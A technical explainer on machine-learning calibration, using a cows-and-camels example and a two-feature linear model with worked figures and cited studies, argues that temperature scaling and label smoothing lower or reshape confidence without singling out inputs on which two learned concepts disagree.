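# Why temperature scaling, label smoothing, focal loss and mixup do not signal concept ambiguity

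## Confidence, calibration and inputs on which two concepts disagree

Concept ambiguity occurs when the labels of a training set fit two or more concepts equally well, but those concepts give different answers on some possible inputs. In the standard example, every training photograph shows either a cow on grass or a camel on sand, so a classifier can label them all correctly by using either the animal or the ground. For a new picture of a cow on sand, the animal concept gives "cow" and the ground concept gives "camel", and nothing in the training set favours either answer.

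*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes a milder version as a thought experiment, with most of the cows in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts. The network reduces its training error by learning a simple rule, that green landscapes are cows and beige landscapes are camels, so it fails on easy pictures of cows on sandy beaches. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) makes the correlation complete, so that an animal classifier and a background classifier both score perfectly, and points out that one labelled picture of a cow in the desert would show which is right. It also cites a collection of chest X-rays in which many of the patients with pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) already have a thin drain in the chest as treatment. A classifier can learn to detect the drain, and its accuracy then falls on untreated patients, who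 are the ones who need a diagnosis.

A training set is confounded when two features always agree with each other and with the label. The cow on sand is a conflict input because its features are familiar but the rival concepts give it different labels. A new photograph of a cow on grass is an agreement input. The AI alignment researchers Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman introduced the term model splintering for when features that used to occur together no longer do and the old label no longer fits well. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with wolves on snow and foxes on grass. Concept extrapolation responds to splintering by extending the concept to the new cases while keeping as much of its meaning as possible.

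"Two concepts" is a simplification. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong describes images with one handwritten digit above another, both zeros or both ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but every curve of every digit could also be used to classify the images. The images therefore contain hundreds of candidate features, and which ones are worth distinguishing depends on which ones later stop occurring together.

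Most classifiers output a confidence score, and engineers can make these scores more reliable with techniques such as temperature scaling, label smoothing, focal loss and mixup. The score for the cow on sand may still be high, because these techniques aim at calibration, which is a property of averages over a stated set of inputs. An average over pictures that include no cows on sand gives no information about such cows.

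### Confidence and calibration

A neural network classifier computes one raw score for each class. These scores are the logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

where z_k is the logit of class k. The classifier predicts the class with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence. With two classes, only the difference between the two logits matters. The difference in favour of the predicted class is the margin, m, and the confidence is the logistic function of it, σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)). A margin of 0 gives a confidence of 0.5, a margin of 2 gives 0.88, and a margin of 4 gives 0.98. Beyond that the curve is nearly flat, and large changes in the margin hardly move the confidence.

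In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) call a network perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence level p, the share of correct predictions among those made with confidence p is p. Of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, for example, about 80 should be right. They found that the networks of their time fell short of this. A 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small photographs in 100 classes, had an average confidence well above its accuracy, while in a five-layer network from the 1990s the two nearly matched. Part of their explanation is that once a network classifies almost all of its training examples correctly, training can still reduce the loss (the quantity that training minimises) by raising confidence. A confounded training set, like the one of cows and camels, is easy to classify correctly, so training can raise confidence a lot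 in this way.

A reliability diagram is a picture of calibration. It groups predictions into bins by confidence and plots the accuracy of each bin against its confidence; a calibrated classifier gives points on the diagonal. The expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number:

ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / n) · |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

Here B_m is the set of predictions in bin m, |B_m| is the number of predictions in that bin, n is the total number of predictions, and acc and conf are the accuracy and average confidence within the bin. If 600 of 1,000 test pictures fall in a bin with average confidence 0.98 and accuracy 0.95, and the other 400 fall in a bin with average confidence 0.75 and accuracy 0.70, the ECE is 0.6 × 0.03 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.038.

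Guo and colleagues explicitly assume that the training, validation and test data all come from the same distribution. This is reasonable for ordinary calibration, but it also means that if the training photographs are confounded, so are the photographs used to measure the ECE.

### Ranking and rejection

In many applications, how a classifier ranks inputs by confidence matters more than the exact probabilities. A hospital may let a classifier decide the cases it is most confident about and send the rest to a doctor. This is called selective classification. The classifier answers if its confidence reaches some threshold and abstains otherwise, and the share of inputs it answers is its coverage. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare such systems with an ideal one that accepts inputs exactly in order of how likely the prediction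 is to be correct. They show that recalibrating every confidence score with the same increasing function has no effect on the comparison. This changes the scores but not their order, so the classifier accepts the same inputs as before at any given coverage.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is a common measure of how well a score separates two groups. In selective classification the groups are usually right and wrong predictions, but for concept ambiguity they are agreement inputs and conflict inputs. AUROC is then the probability that a random conflict input gets a lower confidence than a random agreement input, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a value of 1 means that some confidence threshold separates all the conflict inputs from all the agreement inputs.

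### Why confidence might be low

A classifier's uncertainty about an input can be justified for largely unrelated reasons, and it is easy to mistake a technique that responds to one of them for a technique that detects another.

Labels may be noisy. Suppose 100 near-identical blurred pictures carry 70 "cow" labels and 30 "camel" labels. The usual training loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the labelled class. For these pictures, the loss is lowest when the classifier gives "cow" a probability of 0.7, so a classifier can learn the disagreement from the training data. Rabanser and Papernot treat this noise as a separate source of error and suggest collecting repeated labels as one remedy.

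An input may also be novel, such as a tractor or a photograph taken through fog when the training data included neither. Low confidence would be appropriate, but classifiers often fail to show it. Rabanser and Papernot tested their classifiers on artificially corrupted photographs and on tissue images from a hospital absent from the training data. Rejecting the least confident predictions worked less well as the inputs differed more from the training data.

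The cow on sand fits neither description. Every cow in training was labeled "cow" and every patch of sand was labeled "camel", so there was no noise to learn. The animal and the ground are both familiar, and only their combination is new. The uncertainty is about which concept the labels were meant to teach, and someone who gives the two concepts even odds should give "cow" a probability of 0.5. Lee and colleagues formalize this by considering the set of all functions whose error on the training distribution is below some small bound. They note that predictions on that distribution, including those on held-out examples, cannot distinguish between functions in the set. More photographs of the same sort would not help, but a photograph on which the two concepts disagree might help a great deal. In their experiments, labeling a single well-chosen input was sometimes enough to identify the intended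 concept.

This suggests a two-part test for any technique that changes confidence. The technique should lower confidence more on conflict inputs than on agreement inputs, and it should also move conflict inputs towards the bottom of the confidence ranking. A small model shows why both parts are necessary.

### A model with two features

Let the label y be +1 for camel and −1 for cow. Each picture consists of two numbers, one for the ground and one for the animal, with strengths s_a and s_b. In the training set both numbers always have the sign of the label, so a training picture is x = y · (s_a, s_b). A linear classifier multiplies the two numbers by weights w_a and w_b and adds the results. A positive sum means "camel". The margin in favour of the correct label is then the same for every training picture:

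m = w_a s_a + w_b s_b

Training starts with both weights at zero and uses gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. Suppose the loss is a function ℓ(m) of the margin only. Its gradient with respect to the weights is ℓ′(m) · (s_a, s_b), so every step is a multiple of (s_a, s_b), whatever ℓ is. Since the weights start at zero, at any point in training they equal c · (s_a, s_b) for some number c.

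The rest is substitution. On an agreement input the margin is c(s_a² + s_b²). A cow on sand has the ground of a camel and the animal of a cow, x = (s_a, −s_b), and its score is c(s_a² − s_b²). If the ground is the stronger feature this is positive and the classifier answers "camel". Dividing the conflict margin by the agreement margin gives the reliance ratio:

r = (s_a² − s_b²) / (s_a² + s_b²)

The value of r is 1 if the classifier uses only one feature and 0 if it weighs both equally. Strengths of 3 and 1 give r = (9 − 1) / (9 + 1) = 0.8. The number c cancels, so a loss that depends only on the margin affects the size of the margin but not r. Changing the function ℓ, the learning rate or the number of steps can make c larger or smaller, or stop its growth early. Weight decay shrinks both weights by the same factor at each step, so it doesn't change r either.

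Squaring makes r rise quickly as the features become more imbalanced. In the table, the strengths vary while the agreement margin stays at 5, which gives a confidence of 0.993.

| Strength of ground and animal | r | Margin on a cow on sand | Confidence in "camel" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 1.5 and 1 | 0.38 | 1.92 | 0.872 |
| 2 and 1 | 0.6 | 3 | 0.953 |
| 3 and 1 | 0.8 | 4 | 0.982 |
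| 100 and 1 | 0.9998 | 4.999 | 0.993 |

The last row is less extreme than it looks. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) includes a linear cows-versus-camels problem with the same imbalance, where the animal features have a scale of 0.01 and the background features have a scale of 1. The formula for r does not apply exactly to that problem, because it has noise and the background matches the animal in only 95 to 99 per cent of its standard examples.

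Suppose the strengths are 3 and 1 and some technique halves every margin. Confidence drops from 0.993 to 0.924 on agreement inputs, about 7 points, and from 0.982 to 0.881 on the cow on sand, about 10 points. The conflict input loses more because the logistic curve is steeper at a margin of 4 than at 5. This looks like success on the first part of the test, but r is still 0.8 and the two inputs keep their order. Any softening, meaning any change that lowers confidence in general, can produce this effect, so a fall in confidence needs checking against r or the ranking.

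If all pictures of each kind are identical, the ranking is perfect whenever r is below 1, because the conflict margin is then below the agreement margin. Real pictures vary, so suppose they come in three levels of contrast, which multiply both features by 0.6, 0.9 or 1.2. The training pictures still all lie on one line through the origin, so r does not change. The agreement margins are now 3, 4.5 and 6, and the conflict margins are 2.4, 3.6 and 4.8. The conflict input has the lower margin in six of the nine possible pairs of a conflict input and an agreement input, so the AUROC is 0.67. A system that rejects the less confident half of these six pictures rejects a low-contrast agreement input and accepts a cow on sand as a camel with a confidence of 0.992. If r were 0.6, the conflict margins would be 1.8, 2.7 and 3.6, and the AUROC would be 0.89. With r at its original value of 0.8, halving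 all the margins leaves the AUROC at 0.67.

In the same model, the ECE depends on what the person who checks the answers meant the labels to name, even though the classifier and its outputs stay the same. Suppose again that the pictures have equal contrast, and that one in ten is a conflict input. All the confidences fall into a single bin, with an average of 0.992. If that person meant the labels to name the animal, accuracy is 0.9 and the ECE is 0.092. If they meant the ground, accuracy is 1 and the ECE is 0.008.

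### What the model leaves out

Many other weights, including (1, 0) and (0, 1), also classify the training set perfectly, so the labels did not force the value 0.8. Lee and colleagues built a two-dimensional task of this kind, with labelled points in two opposite quadrants and the other two left ambiguous. They trained 20 linear classifiers on it, with a training incentive for their predictions to differ, and the boundaries spanned the whole range that the data allow. Plain gradient descent from zero gives one point in that range, and a different optimiser gives another. Adam, for example, divides each weight's step by the recent typical size of that weight's gradient. In the two-feature model this division cancels the strengths, so the two weights stay equal, and strengths of 3 and 1 give r = (3 − 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.5. This value is also the same for every loss that depends only on the margin.

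Independent variation in the two features would matter more. If some training cows are faint and others stand on faint grass, the pictures no longer all pull the weights along a single line, and a loss that gives more weight to hard examples can turn the weights in a new direction. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, studied noisy features like these, each of which predicted the label correctly up to 90 per cent of the time. They enlarged one feature relative to the other and compared the decisions of trained models with those of a statistically optimal classifier. Linear models turned out relatively unbiased. This is compatible with the formula in which r approaches 1 as one feature grows, because the noise puts labelled conflict inputs into the training set, which a perfectly confounded set lacks, and a model can learn from them how much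 weight to give each feature.

The linear model's larger omission is depth. Hermann and colleagues found that a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce a bias towards the enlarged feature, and that further layers increased it. They use "availability" to mean how easily a model can extract and use a feature. The linear model represents availability with a single number, the strength, but there is no agreed way to compute such a number for real networks. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) lists candidates that range from the number of straight pieces in the decision boundary to the size of the smallest model that can learn the feature.

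A deep network can also learn its features at different rates, and then the loss may affect which features it ends up using. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) gives a small demonstration with a two-layer network that separates four clusters of points. Adding a regulariser (an extra term in the training objective) to the cross-entropy loss moves the decision boundary to match the one from squared error. In a two-class problem both losses depend only on the margin, so in the linear model the boundary would not have moved. The effect of a training method on r in deep networks therefore has to be determined by experiment.

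## Temperature scaling: one number applied to every input

Temperature scaling changes a network's confidence after training has finished. It leaves the weights as they are and divides all the logits by a single positive number T, the temperature, before the softmax:

p_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

A temperature T above 1 makes the probabilities more even, and as T grows they all approach 1/K, where K is the number of classes. A temperature below 1 moves the highest probability towards 1. Dividing the logits by a positive number keeps them in the same order, so the predicted class and the accuracy don't change.

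To choose T, engineers hold back some labelled inputs from training, run the trained network on them once and save the logits. The average cross-entropy on these inputs then depends only on T, so a one-dimensional search can find the value that minimises it. They use this same T for every later input.

*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) traces the idea to a calibration test that the statistician D. R. Cox published in 1958. The influential paper on its use in neural networks was by Guo and colleagues (2017). In their experiments, temperature scaling cut the ECE of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 from 16.53 to 1.26 per cent, and that of a 152-layer network on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of photographs, from 5.48 to 1.86 per cent. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) reports a similar fall, from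 4.16 to 1.14 per cent, for a 50-layer network on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. All these figures come from test images of the same kind as the held-out ones.

### A worked example

Suppose that 2 per cent of the labels in the cow and camel data are wrong, at random, whatever the picture shows. The animal and the ground still agree with each other in every picture, so the wrong labels are no evidence for either concept. A large network can memorise the wrong labels in its training set and still be very confident on new pictures. Let its margin be 10 on every held-out picture. Its confidence is then 0.99995, but only 98 per cent of its predictions match the labels. The cross-entropy after scaling is

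L(T) = −0.98 ln σ(10/T) − 0.02 ln σ(−10/T)

This is lowest when σ(10/T) = 0.98, so the fitted margin 10/T is ln(0.98/0.02) = ln 49 ≈ 3.89, and T is about 2.57. Every held-out picture now gets a confidence of 0.98, which equals the accuracy, so the ECE falls from 0.02 to zero.

If the network uses only the ground (r = 1), a cow on sand also has a raw margin of 10, and the scaled classifier predicts "camel" with a confidence of 0.98. If the labellers meant the labels to describe the ground, that prediction matches the label 98 per cent of the time and the confidence is exactly right. If they meant the labels to describe the animal, it matches only when the label is wrong, which is 2 per cent of the time.

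With r = 0.8, the raw margin on the cow on sand is 8. Scaling reduces the margin to 3.11, which gives a confidence of about 0.96. A temperature of about 20 would lower that confidence to 0.6, but it would also lower the confidence on ordinary pictures to 0.62, even though the classifier gets 98 per cent of them right. Mattei and Loureiro prove that raising T increases the entropy of the probabilities (a standard measure of how spread out they are) for every input, unless the probabilities are already equal. They also show that, among all probabilities with the same entropy, the scaled ones are the closest to the originals by Kullback-Leibler divergence, so scaling adjusts the amount of uncertainty and otherwise changes the network's output as little as possible.

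Adding labelled conflict inputs to the held-out set would change T, but it would not fix the problem when r = 1. Suppose one in ten held-out pictures is a conflict input, labelled with the animal. Overall accuracy is 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.884. The fitted temperature rises to 4.92, every picture gets a confidence of 0.884, and the ECE is again zero. That confidence is too low for agreement inputs and far too high for conflict inputs.

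*Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (Kubaty, Szatkowski et al., 2026) defines calibration relative to a grouping of the inputs, which makes this result unsurprising. Within each group, the probability that the classifier gives to a class must equal the average probability of that class. The usual definition groups inputs by confidence. If the cow on sand and the camel on sand have the same confidence, they belong to the same group, and only the average over the two matters.

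### Held-out data without errors

In this example, the 2 per cent of wrong labels kept the temperature from falling. Without them the classifier would make no held-out errors, and Mattei and Loureiro prove that the cross-entropy then keeps falling as T falls, so the best temperature is effectively zero. In the two-class case, each correct prediction with margin m contributes ln(1 + e^(−m/T)) to the loss, which always shrinks as T falls. A wrong prediction contributes ln(1 + e^(m/T)), which grows without limit as T approaches zero, so a single error is enough to give the loss a minimum at a positive temperature.

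The noise-free classifier from the two-feature model has strengths of 3 and 1, an agreement margin of 5 and a conflict margin of 4. Its confidence on the cow on sand is 0.982. At a temperature of 0.5 its confidence is 0.9997, and it approaches 1 as T approaches zero. Temperature scaling makes this classifier more confident on every input, including conflict inputs, even though the technique is supposed to reduce overconfidence.

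Mattei and Loureiro give two reasons why a network might make no errors on a held-out set. The network may have learned a truly deterministic relationship between inputs and labels, in which case it was underconfident and scaling corrects this. More realistically, in their view, the held-out set was too small, and scaling will make the network overconfident. A confounded data set without label noise looks like the first case, because either the ground or the animal is enough to determine the label in every available picture.

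One remedy they suggest is to forbid temperatures below 1, which would leave the cow on sand at 0.982. Another is a form of smoothing, which in a simple version adds one imaginary correct prediction and one imaginary error to the count. With 1,000 held-out pictures and no errors, the odds of a correct prediction become 1,001 to 1, the fitted agreement margin is ln 1,001 = 6.91, and the cow on sand gets a margin of 5.53 and a confidence of 0.996. With 100,000 pictures, the same calculation gives a confidence of 0.9999. Collecting more confounded data therefore makes the classifier more confident about the cow on sand, even with smoothing.

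### Information missing from the logits

If the network doesn't use one of the features, replacing the single temperature with a more flexible function of the logits cannot do better. Suppose the logits depend only on the ground. A camel on sand and a cow on the same sand then have identical logits, so any function that computes confidence from the logits gives both pictures the same confidence, regardless of its form or how much data was used to fit it.

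This covers most of the relatives of temperature scaling:

- Matrix scaling multiplies the vector of logits by a matrix and adds a constant for each class.
- Dirichlet calibration does the same to the logarithms of the probabilities.
- Isotonic regression replaces the probability of a class with a non-decreasing step function of it.
- Energy-based calibration computes a separate temperature for each input from the energy of the logits, −ln Σ_j exp(z_j).

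Adding the same amount to every logit changes the energy but not the softmax probabilities. The energy can therefore carry information that the probabilities have lost, but none that the logits lack. Matrix scaling and Dirichlet calibration can change the predicted class, and Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only method linear in the logits or log-probabilities that never does. Being able to change the class doesn't help here, because if matrix scaling changes the prediction for the cow on sand to "cow", it also changes the prediction for the camel on sand to "cow".

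When r is below 1 the logits differ, and a flexible function could in principle give 0.98 at a margin of 10 and 0.5 at a margin of 8, but fitting it to confounded held-out data does not produce this distinction. In the earlier example with three levels of contrast, the agreement margins are 3, 4.5 and 6 and the conflict margins are 2.4, 3.6 and 4.8. If 2 per cent of the labels are wrong at random, the classifier is right on 98 per cent of the held-out camels at every contrast. Given enough data, isotonic regression then fits a flat line at 0.98 for all margins between 3 and 6. Cows on sand with margins of 3.6 and 4.8 fall in this range and also get 0.98. The recalibration has removed the small difference between the margins, even though calibration on the held-out data is perfect.

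Logits can also lack information that the training labels contained. Chidambaram and Ge (2023), in *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps*, study classes that share some inputs. In their simplest example, k classes are arranged in pairs along a line, and each class is spread evenly over an interval of length one. The two intervals in a pair overlap, and in the overlap the correct probability is one half for each class. Chidambaram and Ge consider networks that fit every training point, so that the labelled class has a much higher logit than the rest, the other logits are close together, and the top logit changes little near the point.

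In the overlap, such a network strongly favours one class of the pair and does not distinguish the other from the remaining k − 2. Raising the temperature moves probability from the favoured class to all the others. With 100 classes, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the right answer and a uniform distribution is ln 50, or about 3.9. Chidambaram and Ge prove that the average error grows with the logarithm of k, even if an oracle that knows the true probabilities chooses T. Asymptotically, the scaled network does no better than random guessing. They also prove that d-Mixup, a training method that blends several examples at once, can avoid this on some of the same distributions.

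This kind of overlap is label noise, so a different training method has something to recover, unlike in the cow-on-sand example.

### Temperatures that depend on the input

The argument from equal logits fails for methods that also use other information about the input. A network's inner layers may encode information about the animal even if its logits depend only on the ground, and a calibration method could use that information.

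In *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration*, Joy, Pinto and colleagues (2022) predict a separate temperature for each input. They do this because a fixed temperature typically lowers confidence whether or not a prediction is correct, while some inputs need more confidence and others less. In their tests on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a reduced version of ImageNet, the separate temperatures lowered the ECE over the whole test set.

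On confounded data, however, a flexible temperature has the same ambiguity as the classifier. Let u be +1 for sand and −1 for grass, let v be +1 for a camel and −1 for a cow, and let the temperature be

T = a + b·u·v

In every held-out picture the ground and the animal agree, so u·v = 1 and T = a + b. In the worked example, the loss is lowest when a + b = 2.57. For a cow on sand, u·v = −1 and the temperature is a − b, which the held-out data don't constrain. With a = 50 and b = −47.43, the temperature is about 97, and the confidence at a raw margin of 10 drops to 0.53. This would be a good result, but the held-out data don't favour these values over any others that sum to 2.57.

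The values of a and b then depend on the fitting procedure. Suppose gradient descent starts at a = 1 and b = 0, which gives the ordinary softmax. It changes a and b by equal amounts, because u·v = 1 in all the held-out pictures, and ends at a = 1.785 and b = 0.785. The temperature for the cow on sand is still exactly 1 and its confidence is still 0.99995, while confidence on agreement inputs has fallen to 0.98. The calibrated classifier is now more confident on conflict inputs than on agreement inputs. A real temperature network has many more parameters and need not behave like this, but its temperatures on conflict inputs would depend on similarly arbitrary choices of architecture and starting point.

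*Adaptive Cumulative Mass Calibration with Conformal Prediction* (2025) sets a separate temperature for each input. The method first computes a set of plausible classes, using a procedure fitted to reach a chosen level of reliability, and then searches for the temperature at which the probabilities of those classes add up to that level. If the procedure builds its sets from the classifier's probabilities alone, two inputs with the same logits get the same set and the same temperature.

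Density-aware calibration is more promising. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes it as adjusting each input's temperature according to the input's distance from its nearest neighbours in the network's inner layers. In the two-feature model with strengths of 3 and 1, camels on sand lie at (3, 1) and a cow on sand lies at (3, −1), 2 units away. If the training pictures of each kind vary much less than this, the cow on sand will be unusually far from its nearest neighbours and could get a higher temperature. This distance provides information about the individual input and requires no new labels.

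However, this distance measures novelty. A camel in fog with the same distance would get the same treatment, even if it counts as a camel under both concepts. If the network's inner layers have discarded the information about the animal, the distance is zero.

Roschewitz and colleagues also mention a method that learns to predict a temperature from examples of several domains. They consider it highly impractical because those domains must be available when the method is fitted and reliably represent the later shifts. For the cow on sand, the method would need labelled pictures from a desert farm, and those would show which concept is right without any calibration.

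### Ranking with more than two classes

With two classes, confidence is an increasing function of the margin at any temperature, so temperature scaling cannot change the order of the inputs. With more classes it can. Kubaty and colleagues give an example with four classes and three images:

| Image | Probabilities before scaling | Confidence at T = 0.3 | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 3 |
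|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45, 0.40, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.594 | 0.450 | 0.328 |
| B | 0.20, 0.20, 0.40, 0.20 | 0.771 | 0.400 | 0.296 |
| C | 0.30, 0.38, 0.26, 0.06 | 0.575 | 0.380 | 0.299 |

The order from most to least confident is A, B, C before scaling. It becomes B, A, C at the low temperature and A, C, B at the high one. The order changes because the scaled confidence, p_max^(1/T) / Σ_k p_k^(1/T), depends on all the probabilities. Image B has three unlikely alternatives to its top class. A low temperature reduces their probabilities almost to zero, and a high temperature raises all three. Image A has one likely alternative, which still has a noticeable probability at a low temperature.

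This could matter for concept ambiguity if the network gives some weight to both features. If there are many animals, each with its own kind of ground, a cow on sand might look like image A, with most of the probability split between "cow" and "camel", while a blurred picture might look like image B. At very low temperatures, the ranking depends on the gap between the two highest logits, so images where those logits are close rank at the bottom. At very high temperatures, it depends on the difference between the highest logit and the average logit, and the same images can rank near the top. A low temperature would therefore be better for singling out the cow on sand, but correcting an overconfident network requires a high one.

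In practice the reordering seems to be small. Kubaty and colleagues studied early-exit networks, which have several intermediate classifiers and stop computing once one is confident enough. They used AUROC to measure how well confidence identifies the inputs on which the network should stop, either because the current prediction is correct or because no later one would be. On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling reduced the average ECE of one network's classifiers from 0.21 to 0.02, but the AUROC only rose from 0.82 to 0.83. On ImageNet, the AUROC rose by 0.01 for one network and 0.02 for another. These results come from ordinary test images, so they suggest how much scaling reorders inputs in general but don't measure its effect on conflict inputs.

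### Saturation and fixed thresholds

Even with two classes, softening can help in practice if r is below 1. In the worked example with r = 0.8, the raw confidences are 0.99995 on agreement inputs and 0.9997 on the cow on sand, a barely visible difference because the logistic curve is so flat at these margins. After scaling, they are 0.98 and 0.957. A system that refers every case with a confidence below 0.97 to a person would accept both before scaling, but would refer the cow on sand afterward.

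The improvement comes from the choice of threshold, since a threshold of 0.9998 on the raw confidences would have separated the same pictures. Scaling doesn't help someone who sets the threshold by rank, for example by rejecting the least confident tenth of the inputs. When contrast varies, the two groups overlap, so no threshold separates them fully. With the three levels of contrast above, a threshold that rejects all the cows on sand also rejects two of the three agreement inputs, whatever the temperature.

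Scaling recovers a lost ranking in one case, when limited numerical precision rounds different confidences to the same value. In the common 32-bit format, margins of 25 and 20 both give a confidence of exactly 1, so the two inputs tie. Dividing the logits by 2.57 before computing the softmax gives 0.99994 and 0.9996, which restores the order. Ranking by the margin would also have worked, because the logits already contained the order.

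### Rescaled models under distribution shift

Few experiments on temperature scaling isolate conflict inputs, but many test it on inputs that differ from the held-out data in other ways, usually images distorted by blur, noise or something similar. Distortion is a different problem from the cow on sand, because a blurred cow on grass is still an agreement input with an undisputed label. Blur may well also reduce the margin by weakening both features, whereas a sharp picture of a cow on sand can have the same margin as any training picture.

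Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, carried out the first large comparison of this kind. They applied 16 types of distortion at five intensities to CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Temperature scaling had a low ECE when the shift was small, but its ECE rose significantly as the shift increased. It was still clearly better than no calibration, though averaging the predictions of several networks tended to work better. They also tested CIFAR-10 networks on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes, and temperature scaling produced the highest entropy of all the methods. Softening every prediction would have this effect, so the result alone does not show that scaling picks out unfamiliar inputs.

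Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, compared 180 image classifiers from 16 families. Calibration error still generally grew with distortion intensity, but it grew more slowly for vision transformers and another newer design without convolutions, both before and after temperature scaling. Better calibration under shift therefore came partly from the network itself, so the choice of architecture may matter where rescaling cannot help.

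Later studies confirm that a temperature fitted on clean data may not improve calibration when the inputs change. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that temperature scaling and similar methods significantly improved the calibration of recent models at the two mildest levels of corruption, but could worsen it under severe shifts. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested geospatial models with a temperature fitted once on clean data. For one model, at the third level of added cloud, the ECE was 0.400 without scaling and 0.403 with it.

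In all these experiments, the correct label is fixed in advance. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that the well-known studies of calibration under shift, including Ovadia and colleagues' study, change the inputs but do not consider changes in the distribution of labels. With concept ambiguity, the inputs also change, but the classifier's calibration on them depends as well on which concept the labels were meant to represent.

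Roschewitz and colleagues tested more realistic shifts, such as new medical scanners and photographs from new places, on eight classification tasks. For single models, the most effective strategy was to add a small number of unrelated images (photographs of textures) to the calibration data. This worked with every calibration method they combined it with. Methods designed specifically for shift did not necessarily do much better than simple ones. Improving calibration under shift often worsened it on ordinary test data.

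Softening would explain this trade-off, at least in part. Suppose that one in ten held-out pictures in the worked example is a texture with a random label, and that the network has a margin of 10 on these pictures too. Accuracy on the held-out set drops to 0.932, and the fitted temperature rises from 2.57 to 3.82. With r = 0.8, confidence on the cow on sand falls from 0.96 to 0.89. Confidence on ordinary pictures falls from 0.98 to 0.93, although the classifier still gets 98 per cent of them right, and it remains higher than confidence on the cow on sand.

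## Label smoothing: a ceiling on confidence during training

Label smoothing acts earlier than temperature scaling, while the network is still learning. It alters the training labels so that no picture calls for a confidence of 1. An ordinary label puts all the probability on one class. A smoothed label takes a share α of that probability and spreads it evenly over all K classes:

t_k = (1 − α) · y_k + α / K

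Here y_k is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. Training minimises the cross-entropy between this target and the network's probabilities:

L = −Σ_k t_k ln p_k

Suppose that inputs of some kind belong to class k with probability q_k. Over many such inputs, the average target for class k is (1 − α) q_k + α/K, a weighted average of the true probability and the uniform one, and the network minimizes cross-entropy by outputting exactly this. With two classes and α = 0.1, a true probability of 1 becomes 0.95, and 0.7 becomes 0.68. The order stays the same, so a network that reached the ideal output everywhere would rank its predictions exactly as an ideal network without smoothing would.

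The training labels don't determine q_k for a cow on sand. The uniform part of the target doesn't determine it either, because it affects the loss only on training pictures, and none of them shows a cow on sand.

### A fixed margin and a free split

In the cow and camel data with clean labels, α = 0.1 gives the labelled class a target of 0.95. Written as a function of the margin, the loss is

ℓ(m) = −0.95 ln σ(m) − 0.05 ln σ(−m)

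The label-smoothed loss falls until the margin reaches ln(0.95/0.05) = ln 19 ≈ 2.94, then rises. Ordinary cross-entropy keeps falling as the margin grows.

In the two-feature model, the smoothed loss fixes the sum of the two features' contributions to the margin, w_a s_a and w_b s_b, at 2.94 but not their split. All the classifiers in this table have the same training loss, the lowest possible one:

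| Contribution of ground and animal | r | Confidence on agreement inputs | Answer for a cow on sand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.94 and 0 | 1 | 0.95 | "camel", 0.95 |
| 2.65 and 0.29 | 0.8 | 0.95 | "camel", 0.91 |
| 1.47 and 1.47 | 0 | 0.95 | undecided, 0.5 |
| 0 and 2.94 | 1 | 0.95 | "cow", 0.95 |

For strengths of 3 and 1, gradient descent from zero gives r = 0.8 with or without smoothing, because the loss still depends only on the margin. The classifier is undecided about the cow on sand when the two strengths are equal, and smoothing doesn't change that.

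The loss even allows splits that push confidence above the ceiling on other pictures. If the ground contributes 5 and the animal −2.06, the margin on training pictures is still 2.94. On a cow on sand, the animal's contribution changes sign, so the margin becomes 7.06 and the confidence in "camel" is 0.999. Gradient descent from zero doesn't reach this split in this model.

Compared with the earlier classifier, whose agreement margin was 5, smoothing lowers confidence from 0.993 to 0.95 on agreement inputs and from 0.982 to 0.91 on the cow on sand. A fixed threshold may now flag the cow on sand, as it may after temperature scaling, but the AUROC with the three levels of contrast stays at 0.67.

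Label smoothing has one advantage over temperature scaling. When the held-out pictures contain no label errors, temperature scaling pushes every confidence towards 1, while smoothing keeps the confidence on agreement inputs at 0.95. But the classifier is always right on those inputs, so it is underconfident, with an ECE of 0.05. Fitting a temperature to correct this removes the ceiling.

### What smoothing erases inside the network

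Real networks are often so overconfident that the ceiling improves their calibration. Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (*When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, 2019) trained a 56-layer network on CIFAR-100 and measured an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.150. Smoothing with α = 0.05 reduced it to 0.024, about as low as the 0.021 they got from temperature scaling. On ImageNet, smoothing reduced the ECE from 0.071 to 0.035 and temperature scaling reduced it to 0.022, though they had not tuned α much.

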